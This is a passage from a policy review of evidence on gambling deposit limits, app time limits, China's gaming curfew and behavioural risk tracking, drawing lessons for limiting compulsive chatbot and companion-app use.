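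About 64% of recipients opened the message, but only around 1% of customers in each group set up a tool. Weekly gambling deposits were 1.2% lower after the first message and 3.0% lower after the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 10% to a small rise.

The Behavioural Insights Team is somewhat encouraged that deposits and net losses both moved in the hoped-for direction. Their agreement adds little evidence, because net losses are calculated partly from deposits and the two would usually move together. The results also don't show that the tools are useless, since hardly anyone adopted them.

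Some customers probably gave up on setting up a tool because they could read about the tools in the app but had to call or message the bank to activate one. Between 19% and 31% of people who clicked for more information set up a tool. These people were unusually interested, so a simpler process would not produce such high rates among all customers. Customers can also get around a bank's limit by gambling with cash, an e-wallet or another bank account.

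### Why so few people set limits

Uptake depends heavily on when people get the offer. Nearly half of new Paf customers set a limit when the registration form asked for one, and bet365 reports a similar share among its new customers. About 4% of established bet365 customers set one, as did fewer than 1% of the Australians, who had already declined once. Setting a limit interrupts what established customers came to do, whereas new customers are already filling in a form.

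Making limits easier to set also leads more people to set them, but it does not always reduce gambling. In an earlier trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, emails with a direct link to the tool raised limit-setting from 6.9% to 8.5%, but gambling did not fall.

Human contact may be more persuasive than a link. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish study, found that 10% of customers assigned to phone calls later set a limit, compared with 5% of controls.

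The Behavioural Insights Team explored the reasons people give for avoiding responsible gambling tools through 30 in-depth interviews, a diary study, a survey and workshops. Some people did not know which tools existed or where to find them. Others did not see their gambling as harmful and thought the tools were for people in crisis. Shame kept some from looking for help. People who did start using a tool sometimes gave up because it was easy to get round or because the urge to gamble returned.

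If people think limits are for addicts, setting one feels like admitting to an addiction, so only people in serious trouble do it, which confirms the belief. Presenting a limit as an ordinary part of opening an account may break this cycle better than a warning sent later.

Low uptake is not always a failure, because many customers spend so little that a limit would change nothing. In the second bet365 trial, people who set limits had deposited an average of £983 in the previous month, compared with £264 for those who did not. The few who respond may therefore include many of the people with most to gain. But some customers later remove their limits, and in the first bet365 trial those who did lost about three times as much over the month as those who kept them.

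### Time limits on phones

Chatbot users mostly spend time rather than money, so experiments with time limits on phone apps are more relevant to them than studies of deposit limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran the most detailed of these experiments, reported in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and randomly gave some of them a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

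The tool warned users five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Most users could ask for extra time. Some could get it at once, but many had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes. Other users could not get extra time.

Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the control group, a reduction of 16%. The effect faded only slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. This is stronger evidence than the Australian comparison, because people were randomly assigned to get the tool. It is also clearer than the Finnish result, because most people who were offered limits used them. In the last three weeks, about 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their previous level of use.

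The economists explain the result with a simple model. Before using an app, a person values *x* hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, the person chooses as if the value were:

u(x) + γx

Here γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is above zero, people use the app for longer than they would have chosen beforehand. A limit helps them keep to that earlier choice. The model also includes habit, meaning that using an app more today makes a person want it more tomorrow. With both included, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22 minutes was measured directly.

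People with limits spent about 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, which offset roughly half of the time saved, so their total time on the phone fell by only about 10 minutes a day. They also reported slightly more use of the restricted services on other devices.

The limits had small benefits. Participants who had them reported less compulsive phone use, such as staying on longer than they intended or losing sleep, and were more likely to say their phone improved their life. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

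A separate part of the experiment suggests that a few weeks of lower use can weaken a habit. The researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they ended. The payments did not detectably increase the use of other apps. People who have a reason to cut down seem to behave differently from people whose access is blocked, although the researchers could not explain the difference.

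The high uptake probably reflects how the researchers introduced the tool. In a survey, they asked participants how much time they wanted to spend on each app, showed them how to set a limit and encouraged them to use those figures as their limits. Before the experiment, only 23% had said they were moderately or very interested in limits. Allcott and colleagues expect simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic.

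In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers to build in such tools and regularly prompt people to use them. The gambling trials give reason for caution about the prompts, which may achieve nothing if people respond by setting a generous limit and then raising it.

Limits also need to be hard to ignore. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for controlling video use, notes that tools with stricter enforcement generally reduce screen time more. It gives Apple's Screen Time as an example of a limit that users can easily dismiss. But a strict tool may also lead people to uninstall it.

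### Timers for chatbots

People can already set a timer on a chatbot app in their phone's settings. A phone timer can cover several chatbots at once, but it won't stop someone who moves to a laptop. A timer built into the chatbot account would work on both devices, but it wouldn't cover a competitor's chatbot. Given how much time moved to other apps in the phone experiment, a careful user would want both timers.

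None of these trials tested a chatbot, but they suggest how to design a timer for one. The company could offer the timer when someone creates an account or a new companion, ask how much time they would like to spend, and leave the answer box empty. It should not ask them to justify their answer. A warning five minutes before the end would give them time to finish a conversation, and any increase in the limit could take effect the next day.

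The delay would be the main improvement on what many compulsive users already do for themselves. Some of the Reddit users described earlier kept deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app. Deleting the app imposes almost no delay, because a person can reinstall it in a minute.

A delay is harder to justify for a general assistant, because a student who has used up a one-hour daily limit on idle conversation may still need help with an assignment due at midnight. Limiting only a particular companion or type of roleplay would avoid this problem. Users could get around the limit by starting the same conversation in an ordinary chat, but having to do so deliberately may make some of them stop.

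Attachment may also make people less willing to set a limit. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a partner may feel that limiting their time together is a betrayal, a concern gamblers rarely have about slot machines. A limit framed as protecting sleep might be easier to accept than one framed as spending less time with the companion.

A company could test a timer by offering it to a random half of its users and counting all of them in the results, including those who decline. If it reported only on people who kept their timers, it would repeat the mistake shown by the Finnish data.

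### Parental controls

Parental controls resemble self-set timers, except that somebody else sets the limit. OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Either can end the link, but the parent gets a notification if the teenager does.

The gambling trials offer little direct guidance on parental controls, since they studied adults who chose their own limits. Parents can choose whether to use these controls, so uptake is still a problem. They have to know that the setting exists, think that their child might need it and persuade the child to link accounts. Families where nobody pays much attention are the least likely to do this.

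An adult who sets a timer wants it to work, at least at first, but a teenager whose parents impose one without agreement has good reason to get round it. A second account, a different chatbot or a friend's phone would be enough. Parents could then believe the problem was solved while the teenager's compulsive use continued out of their sight.

A shared decision might work better. The teenager could choose the bedtime, and the parent could hold the power to change it. This keeps the main advantage of pre-commitment and adds someone who won't give in at 1 am. Adults could make the same arrangement with a partner or friend.

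Time limits also raise fewer privacy concerns than letting parents read conversations. A parent can enforce a bedtime without seeing what a teenager has written about friends, sexuality or trouble at home. But if the trouble at home involves the parent, even a time limit could cut the teenager off from a source of support.

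## Default and mandatory limits

Voluntary limits protect only the people who set them. A default or mandatory limit applies to everyone from the start, including customers who would never have looked for one. How much it restricts them depends on what they must do to exceed it.

Suppose a gambling site has a limit of €700 a month and a customer wants to deposit €900. If the limit is a default, she can enter a higher figure herself. If the operator lifts the limit only after a check, she must first show that she can afford to lose more. If the limit is an absolute cap, she has to wait until next month to deposit the other €200. The last two limits are mandatory because she cannot remove them herself.

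Some rules that regulators call mandatory are much weaker than this. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 30 European countries required customers to set a limit with each operator before gambling, but not all eight capped that limit. Without a cap, a customer can comply by entering €100,000. Only seven of the 30 countries had a legal maximum for any kind of financial limit.

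### Limits that follow the player

The table compares four countries that do have maximums, based on the rules in autumn 2024.

| | Monthly maximum | Can a customer exceed it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | €700 in net deposits (€300 for under-24s) | Yes, after an affordability check | Each operator separately |
| **Norway** | 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) in losses, including at most 7,500 kroner on online casino games | No | Each of two monopolies separately |
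| **Finland** | €2,000 in losses on fast games, and €500 a day | No | The whole legal market, which one monopoly runs |
| **Germany** | €1,000 in deposits | Yes, with proof of finances, up to €30,000 | Nearly all licensed online gambling |

In Norway and Finland, players can't easily avoid their limits by switching operators because there is almost nowhere else to gamble legally. Germany has dozens of competing operators, so its gambling authority keeps a central file of every customer's limit. Marionneau and colleagues found no other country with a binding limit that applies across competing operators.

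The German system combines all three types of limit. Customers choose their own deposit limit when they register. To avoid suggesting a large amount, the form mentions the €1,000 maximum only if they try to exceed it. The authority can raise a customer's maximum to €10,000 after a check, but the customer must then also accept a loss limit of at most 20% of the new deposit limit, which is €2,000 for someone allowed to deposit €10,000. An operator can let at most 1% of its active customers deposit between €10,000 and €30,000, and nobody can deposit more than €30,000.

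Researchers know little about whether the German system works. Marionneau and colleagues call for an evaluation because other countries could learn from it. Spain is already moving towards a nationwide deposit limit (Evans, 2026, *Spain pushes further towards centralisation with nationwide deposit limits*). A reform planned for January 2027 would probably move Finland the other way, replacing its single system with separate limits at each operator.

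### The two Dutch rules

The best evidence on mandatory limits comes from the Netherlands, where two rules took effect on 1 October 2024. The Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, describes both in *Measurement of effects on online gambling*.

Under the first rule, customers who want a deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24, must contact the operator. Operators must also warn existing customers with higher limits about the risks. This rule works much like a default, because customers can still have a high limit if they take an extra step.

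The second rule applies to net deposits, which are deposits minus withdrawals. When a customer's net deposits in a calendar month exceed €700, or €300 for those under 24, the operator should normally block further deposits until the next month. The operator can lift the block if the customer can afford to lose more.

The regulator compared records from before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
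|---|---|---|
| Accounts with net deposits over the threshold | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 in a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The licensed operators' revenue (stakes minus prizes) was 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024. Revenue fell less than the average loss per account did because the number of active accounts kept growing.

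The first rule also changed what customers chose. Before October 2024, the vast majority of new customers set limits above €350, or €150 if they were under 24. Afterwards, fewer than half did. But lower limits don't necessarily reduce losses, as the bet365 trial showed. The two rules also began on the same day, so the regulator's figures can't separate their effects.

The pattern of losses suggests that the block caused most of the rule's effect on heavy gamblers. After the change, more accounts lost about €300 or €700 in a month, the amounts at which the block applies. Losses under €100 barely changed. A rule that only made people think about their gambling would probably have affected small and large losses more evenly.

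Some accounts still lose more than €1,000 a month. Their owners may have passed the affordability check, or may be losing earlier winnings, which a deposit limit does not restrict. The checks were also uneven at first. The regulator criticised operators for this in February 2025 and thinks its criticism may explain the further drop to 2.2%. Evans (2026) reports in *KSA tightens rules on online gambling deposit means testing* that inspections still found shortcomings the following year.

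### What else changed in the Netherlands

The Dutch figures compare the same market before and after the change, with no control group. The government raised gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. Operators could have responded with smaller prizes, less advertising or fewer games, any of which could change how much people lose. A ban on gambling companies sponsoring television programmes and events also took effect in July 2024, and the European football championship increased betting that summer.

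Kansspelautoriteit and Ministerie van Financiën's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) concludes that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the tax from those of the new rules. However, revenue fell sharply in October 2024, three months before the first tax rise, and then stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the rules caused the drop.

Licensed online gambling in the European Union grew by about 11% in 2025, according to industry data in Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), while monthly revenue in the Netherlands stayed at around €100 million. A general decline in gambling therefore probably doesn't explain the Dutch results. Countries differ too much for this comparison to replace a proper control group, but the limits probably caused most of the fall in very large losses on licensed sites.

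The Dutch reform has shown a large effect on recorded losses but none yet on harm. In a survey in spring 2025, about six months after the reform, 9% of online gamblers scored in the highest risk band of the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the same as a year earlier. The moderate-risk share rose from 9% to 11%. The number of people in treatment for gambling addiction also rose again in 2025. The survey may have come too early to detect an improvement, and treatment numbers can rise because more people seek help.

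A Swedish deposit cap has a better reported result, but the evidence for it is weaker. In 2022, the state-owned operator Svenska Spel limited its 18- and 19-year-old customers to deposits of 1,000 kronor (about €88) a month. Marionneau and colleagues report the company's own estimate that the cap helped cut the share of these customers with potentially harmful gambling from 9% to 3%. Teenagers who wanted to spend more could have moved to a competitor and dropped out of the company's figures.

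### Several accounts, several limits

The Dutch limit applies to each account, so a customer can get a second allowance by registering with a second operator. Players had an average of 2.4 accounts in 2025. At €700 per account, that average allows net deposits of €1,680 a month without an affordability check. With 27 licensed operators active in December 2025, the theoretical maximum was €18,900 a month.

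The regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, at first saw no sign that players were exploiting this. Players averaged 2.5 accounts in the first months after the change and 2.4 later. But it then found that the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.38 million in the second, while the number of players did not rise. The average number of licensed sites a player visited over six months also rose, from 2.8 in late 2024 to 3.2 in late 2025.

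A minority of players accounts for this high average. In the second half of 2025, 60% visited only one licensed site, so for them the limit worked as intended. Another 21% visited four or more, which would allow at least €2,800 a month. Some people open several accounts to compare odds or collect bonuses, but heavy gamblers have the most reason to open another.

The loophole also makes the average loss per account a misleading measure of success. Someone who used to lose €900 on one site and now loses €450 on each of two has not cut down at all, but the average loss per account has halved. The official figures contain a similar contrast:

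| Average monthly loss | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Per account | €77 | €73 |
| Per player | €117 | €124 |

The loss per player was still about 23% lower than the €160 a month that players lost in the first half of 2024, so most players did not move their full losses to new accounts. This figure is less certain than the account data because the regulator estimates the number of players from a panel that includes only about 300 online gamblers.

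Tupikova (2026), in *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*, reports that accounts rose again in early 2026 while the number of players held steady. Licensed online revenue also grew by about 11% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, although the men's football World Cup may explain part of that. The government described the licensed market as stabilising in a letter accompanying the regulator's autumn figures, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026).

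### Did players move to illegal sites?

Some players may have avoided the limits by moving to unlicensed sites, which do not apply them. Google searches for the 100 leading illegal sites averaged 765,000 a month before October 2024 and 941,000 afterwards, a 23% increase. The regulator initially took this as a sign that the illegal market had grown.

That evidence now looks weaker. The regulator later found that the most extreme swings in its search data came from just three sites, and it suspects their operators manipulated the numbers. Without those sites, the estimates show illegal gambling growing steadily, much as it had in earlier years. The new limits may have contributed to this growth, but it began before they were introduced.

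Estimates of the licensed operators' share of the money people lose online have changed several times:

- Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Najaar 2025* (2025) gave a share of 49% for the first half of 2025, slightly lower than in late 2024.
- After removing the three suspicious sites, the regulator revised that to 56% and estimated 53% for the second half of the year.
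- Its October 2026 figures put the share at 59% for 2025, up from 54% in 2024, according to Evans (2026), in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*.

The 59% is higher than both revised half-year figures, so the estimates must use different methods or data. They do not reliably show whether the licensed share has risen or fallen since the reform. Kansspelautoriteit (2026) suggested in its annual report that the new rules might explain a decline, but did not establish that they caused one.

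Few people seem to gamble illegally. In the second half of 2025, about 91% of players used only licensed sites, and another 4% used both licensed and illegal sites. But if the spring revenue estimate and the player estimate are right, people who use illegal sites lose roughly €1,800 a month there, compared with about €200 for an active player on licensed sites. That gap is large enough to cast doubt on the estimates, but if it is even partly real, a few people moving to illegal sites could cancel much of the benefit of the limits.

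*Kansspelen* (2026), a letter from the Dutch state secretary for justice and security to parliament, reports a survey in which more than a third of people who use illegal sites met the criteria for high-risk gambling. This does not show that the limits drove them there, because people with serious problems may seek out illegal sites for other reasons, such as having excluded themselves from licensed ones.

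### One limit for the whole market

The Dutch government plans to close the multiple-account loophole with a single deposit limit across all licensed operators. The regulator would run a central register, and customers could exceed the limit only after passing a test with three steps:

1. Is the customer under legal guardianship or financial administration? If so, the answer is no.
2. Does the customer have registered payment arrears? If so, the answer is again no.
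3. Do the customer's income and, to some extent, savings leave enough after essential costs?

Someone with no financial interest in the result would carry out the test. This would remove a conflict of interest in the present system, in which operators decide whether their own customers can afford to lose more.

A shared limit would stop people from getting a separate allowance at each site, but it would also make illegal sites more attractive to anyone who reaches it. *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*, Focus Gaming News' account of the regulator's spring figures, reports that the regulator's chair, Michel Groothuizen, supports tougher action against illegal sites for this reason. The state secretary also warns that players are more likely to move to illegal sites as more of them have to take the test.

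Setting the amount involves a trade-off. A limit of €200 across all operators would protect more people from losses they can't afford, but it would send many ordinary players through a financial check. A limit of €2,000 would affect few people and allow more than most households can safely lose. The government has not yet chosen a figure. If it picks one close to the present €700, the limit will become much tighter for people with four accounts but won't change for those with one.

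### Choosing a default amount

A default limit needs no financial checks because customers can change it themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team tested one in an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, a sample that overrepresented regular gamblers. It randomly showed each participant one of four screens for setting a deposit limit.

| Screen | Average limit chosen |
|---|---|
| Optional, with an empty box | £77 |
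| Compulsory, with an empty box | £80 |
| Compulsory, with a default of £50 | £62 |
| Compulsory, with a default of £50 and an extra step to change it | £57 |

The £50 default lowered the limits people chose, probably because some accepted it and others adjusted from it. Requiring people to choose a limit helps mainly by covering those who would otherwise have none. The average limit was £80 in the compulsory group and £77 in the optional group, but the £77 leaves out the 10% of the optional group who set no limit. If they counted as having the experiment's maximum of £500, that group's average would be about £119.

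About seven in ten people in the default groups said deposit limits would make them feel more secure. The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that defaults don't make people feel constrained, but this goes beyond its evidence, because nobody in the experiment was gambling or reached their limit. People may feel differently when a payment is declined while they are gambling.

The experiment also could not test whether a lower limit leads to lower losses. To test that, an operator would need to randomly assign new customers different default limits and then track their spending, preferably across several companies. The trial should also check whether some people end up with a higher limit than they would have chosen. Someone who would have entered £20 in an empty box may accept a default of £50 because it looks like a recommendation.

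### China's limits on gaming time

The closest test of a time cap comes from video games. In November 2019, China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021 it tightened the limit to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Games companies must verify players' identities to enforce the rules.

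Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed about seven billion hours of play. After the 2019 rule, accounts were 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling would count as a meaningful increase, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. But they found no sign of the reduction the government wanted, and an analysis of the 2021 rule did not change this conclusion.

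The study's data did not separate children from adults. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule had stopped every one of them, heavy play would have fallen by only 20%. Growth in gaming among adults could have hidden a fall of that size. Like the Dutch figures, the study lacked a control group. It is good evidence that the rule did not reduce heavy gaming overall, but weaker evidence about the rule's effect on children.

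If China's rule did fail, evasion is a likely reason. A child can play on a parent's account, and the company's records will show an adult playing. The Dutch limit is harder to evade this way because the operator can stop the payment and few adults would let someone else gamble with their bank account. A limit on chatbot time would have the same weakness as China's, and most chatbot companies verify less about their users than Chinese games companies must.

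### What to cap in a chatbot

A chatbot company could cap minutes, messages, night-time use or spending. Each of these would restrict different people.

Minutes are the most obvious unit for a limit, but they are hard to count. A user may leave a conversation open while cooking dinner, or spend ten minutes reading one long answer. A coding assistant may work for an hour after a single instruction while the user does something else. A company could count only the time someone spends typing, reading or speaking, but it would have to guess when a silent user was still paying attention.

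**Messages** are easier to count, and a cap on them would restrict conversation more than work. An evening of roleplay may involve hundreds of short messages, while a request to analyse a spreadsheet may take three. But people could get round the cap by writing longer messages, and someone who talks to a chatbot by voice does not send messages in the usual sense. The cap could also stop a student who asks many short questions while revising for an exam.

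Night-time use is the most closely linked to a specific harm, because people who chat at 3 am are usually losing sleep. Finland already blocks gambling deposits between midnight and 6 am. A night-time limit on chatbots would leave daytime work alone, and the company would not have to decide how many hours of use are too many. People who work night shifts should be able to choose different hours. As with an enforced break, users would still need a way to reach crisis support.

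Spending is the easiest thing to cap because a company can decline a payment, as a gambling operator does. Some companion apps sell virtual gifts, extra messages or more intimate features, and for someone who repeatedly buys these late at night, a monthly cap would work much like a deposit limit. It would make no difference to people who pay nothing or a flat fee.

The best default is probably a night-time pause on companion features, with any change taking effect the next day. A monthly spending cap would also make sense for apps that sell extras. Limits on minutes or messages seem more suitable as settings that users choose, since the right amount varies so much from person to person.

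Following the first Dutch rule, companies could let users set any limit on hours or spending but require an extra step for unusually high ones, such as confirming the choice the next morning. Because long hours alone are a poor sign of harm, a company could choose the threshold by surveying its users to find the point at which many more of them report lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down.

The Dutch loophole would be worse for chatbots. A user could spend an hour a day on each of three companion apps with one-hour limits, and can often open a second account on the same app. A shared limit like Germany's would require a central record of who uses which chatbot and for how long. Even if that record contained no conversations, it could show that someone uses a romantic companion every night, which could be embarrassing or dangerous if it leaked. A phone timer doesn't require a central record,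 but it covers only one device.

### The objection to rationing adults

Many people would object that adults should decide for themselves how to spend their money and time. A mandatory limit overrides that choice for everyone, including people who gamble heavily without harm and lonely people who find comfort in a chatbot. The Dutch state secretary acknowledges in a letter to parliament that putting protection first will limit players' freedom to make every choice themselves.

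A high limit restricts few people. Before the Dutch reform, about nine in ten accounts were already below the blocking threshold, so their owners lost little freedom. A limit may also help people who struggle with self-control stick to what they decided when calm. But this does not justify restricting a wealthy gambler who knows the odds and enjoys high stakes. Under the Dutch affordability check, he can continue if he shows that he has the money, though he gives up some privacy.

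Income and debts show roughly how much a gambler can afford to lose, but no comparable check shows how many hours someone can talk to a chatbot without harm. To set a limit on that basis, a company would have to ask about a user's health, work and relationships, and most people would rightly find such questions more intrusive than showing a payslip.

A gambler who reaches a deposit limit keeps money they would otherwise have lost, while a time limit on chatbot use gives the user back some hours but ends a conversation that may have been useful or consoling. Limits on conversation also come closer than limits on bets to restricting what people can read and say.

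Public support for compulsory gambling limits does not show that chatbots should have them either. About six in ten participants in the British default experiment favoured a compulsory deposit limit, but a majority who would rarely reach a limit can easily support restricting the minority who would. The supporters were also considering gambling, where few people doubt that large losses do harm.

For adults, current evidence supports default limits on chatbot use better than mandatory ones. A default is still a form of influence, because some of the people it affects never think about it. But anyone who objects can change it, so a badly chosen default does far less harm than a badly chosen cap. A mandatory cap on spending is easier to defend than one on time, because losing money is a clearer harm and a company could allow exceptions through an ordinary affordability check.

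The objection is much weaker for children, who already cannot legally buy alcohol or place bets. For them, the difficulty is enforcement. A strict limit would impose identity checks on every adult even if children evaded it by using a parent's account.

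## Tracking behaviour and contacting people at risk

Limits that apply to everyone restrict many people who have no problem. Behavioural tracking lets an operator search its records for customers who seem to be in trouble and contact only them.

The process starts with account records, which include every deposit and bet. Software turns these into risk indicators, such as how often a customer gambles after midnight. A model combines the indicators into a score, and the operator decides how to respond to customers with high scores. It might message them, phone them or suspend their accounts.

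Only that last step can help anyone, so detection and action need separate tests.

### From account records to a risk score

Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races in Norway, uses a machine-learning system called Mentor. According to *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025), Mentor sorts customers into four groups, from no risk to high risk, based on trends in how many days they play, how many bets they place, how much they lose and what loss limits they set. It updates the groups daily.

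High limits seem to go with high risk. Among customers whose last limit in 2021 was between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner a month, 46% reached the moderate-risk or high-risk group at some point in 2023, compared with 2% of those who chose a limit of 5,000 kroner or less. But Mentor uses changes in limits to calculate risk, so part of this link comes from the calculation itself, as Tørdal and colleagues acknowledge.

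Evidence for other indicators varies. In *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023) reviewed 56 articles and two reports and found general support for late-night gambling as a sign of risk. Chasing losses is harder to detect because the results depend on how researchers define it. Making several deposits in one session is a fairly consistent sign of risk, but some studies found little evidence that people raise their stakes after losing. In one study, people gambled less after an immediate loss and more after losing over a longer period. In another, higher-risk gamblers more often showed a "saw-tooth" pattern, in which their stakes climbed gradually and then collapsed, perhaps because they ran out of money.

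Payments are the best-supported source of indicators. *AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025) counted 65 indicators across 68 studies, and five of the ten with the strongest evidence concerned payments, such as the number and size of deposits. The reviewers found little academic support for treating contact with the company or use of responsible gambling tools as signs of risk, though guidance documents often recommend watching for both. They could not assess many commercial systems because the methods are secret.

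A research summary from the University of Sydney reports that models using 30 days of account data performed about as well as models using six months. A company could therefore start looking for signs of gambling problems soon after a customer joins. The number of gambling accounts a person held was also an important variable, but a single operator can't see that number, and the researchers had to get it from a survey.

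### The label problem

To train a model, researchers need data on past customers, with a label showing whether each one had a gambling problem. Many studies use self-exclusion as the label because operators already record it, but people exclude themselves for many reasons.

*Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 British customers of the betting company Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. Half had held their accounts for less than a week, and 19% had been active for less than a day. The researchers compared them with 141 customers whose accounts Unibet had closed after they reported a gambling addiction. On average, the customers who reported an addiction had spent three to 13 times as much as the self-excluders, depending on how long the self-excluders had been active.

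Earlier studies that Catania and Griffiths cite found similar problems. In one, 26% of self-excluders said they excluded themselves because they were annoyed with the operator. In another, 23% had made no deposits in the previous year.

Someone who self-excludes on the first day may still have a serious problem. They may have lost heavily on another site, or opened the account during a relapse and regretted it, but their record contains too little gambling for a model to learn from. Using self-exclusion as the training label also marks most people with gambling problems as customers without one, because they never exclude themselves.

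Asking customers about their gambling gives a better label. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths matched online casino players' account data with the players' own reports of gambling problems. Their two models had areas under the curve of 0.73 and 0.67, according to *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*. The area under the curve is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen customer without a problem. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. These models ranked about three in ten such pairs wrongly.

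These models can remain useful for years. Researchers in Quebec surveyed 9,145 users of a gambling website in 2019 and 11,258 in 2022, and reported in *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* that their detection system was effective and stable. But few studies check their models against what gamblers report. Delfabbro and colleagues add that models have difficulty distinguishing moderate-risk gamblers from people with no problem, which makes them less useful for prevention.

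### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Even a good model produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose that 1% of a company's users are at risk. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of everyone else alone. These figures are invented, but they describe quite a good model. Among 10,000 users, the result would be:

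| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged users, or about 14%, are truly at risk. The general formula is:

share of flagged users at risk = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all users who are at risk. If it were 20% instead of 1%, 80% of the people flagged by the same model would actually be at risk. A model can therefore look excellent in a study that recruits many problem gamblers and do much worse among ordinary customers.

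Real data show the same effect. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* tested simple thresholds for safer gambling in surveys from two parts of Australia. Only 6.8% to 11.5% of the gamblers who exceeded the thresholds were experiencing harm. The thresholds were much better at identifying people who were fine, since more than 98% of those who stayed within them reported no harm.

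A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the highest scores, but it will then miss more people who need help. It can tolerate many false alarms if they lead only to a polite message, but being wrong about six people in seven would be unacceptable if it suspended their accounts. A sensible system would start with a mild action and use a stronger one only with more evidence, such as the person's own answers to a few questions.

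### Phoning the people who lose the most

The best evidence that contacting gamblers helps comes from Norway, where the state operator Norsk Tipping phones some of the customers who lose the most. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) tested these calls in a randomised trial, reported in *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*. The 3,009 participants came from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most in the previous year (Riley and colleagues mistakenly give 5% in their review). They had lost an average of 88,197 kroner in 2016.

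The researchers formed groups of three customers of the same sex with similar ages and losses. They randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes the calls. The staff were trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. They told customers that they were among those who had lost the most, asked them to estimate their losses for the year, and offered to give the true figure. They then encouraged customers to reflect on it, and helped anyone who wanted to set a limit or take a break. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter covered much the same points.

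The researchers measured theoretical loss. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* summarises the results after 12 weeks, and the trial's follow-up paper gives those for the full year:

| Fall in theoretical loss | Phone call | Letter | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 weeks | 29% | 15% | 3% |
| Over 12 months | 30% (d = 0.44) | 13% (d = 0.18) | 7% (d = 0.11) |

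Cohen's d, like Hedges' g, expresses a change in standard deviations. Here it seems to describe the change within each group, since the group with no contact has its own figure. The benefit of a call over no contact is therefore smaller than 0.44. Assuming that the matched groups started at the same level, customers who received a call had theoretical losses about a quarter lower over the year than those who were not contacted. That is still a large effect for a six-minute conversation, and it hardly faded, whereas the letter's advantage over no contact fell by half, from 12 percentage points to six.

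The one-year percentages come from the 596 groups of three in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. People who answer the phone and agree to talk may be more willing to change than people who don't. When the researchers also counted the customers they failed to reach, both calls and letters still did better than no contact. They report a clear advantage for calls over letters only among the customers they reached.

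In *New research*, an article on Norsk Tipping's website, Jonsson explains why the true figure can have such an effect. Customers typically guess their losses at 20% to 60% of the real amount, because they remember wins better than losses and lose the money gradually. Staff can then ask someone who has lost 75,000 kroner whether they plan to set aside the same amount for gambling next year. Almost everyone says no, and many are ready to lower their loss limit during the call.

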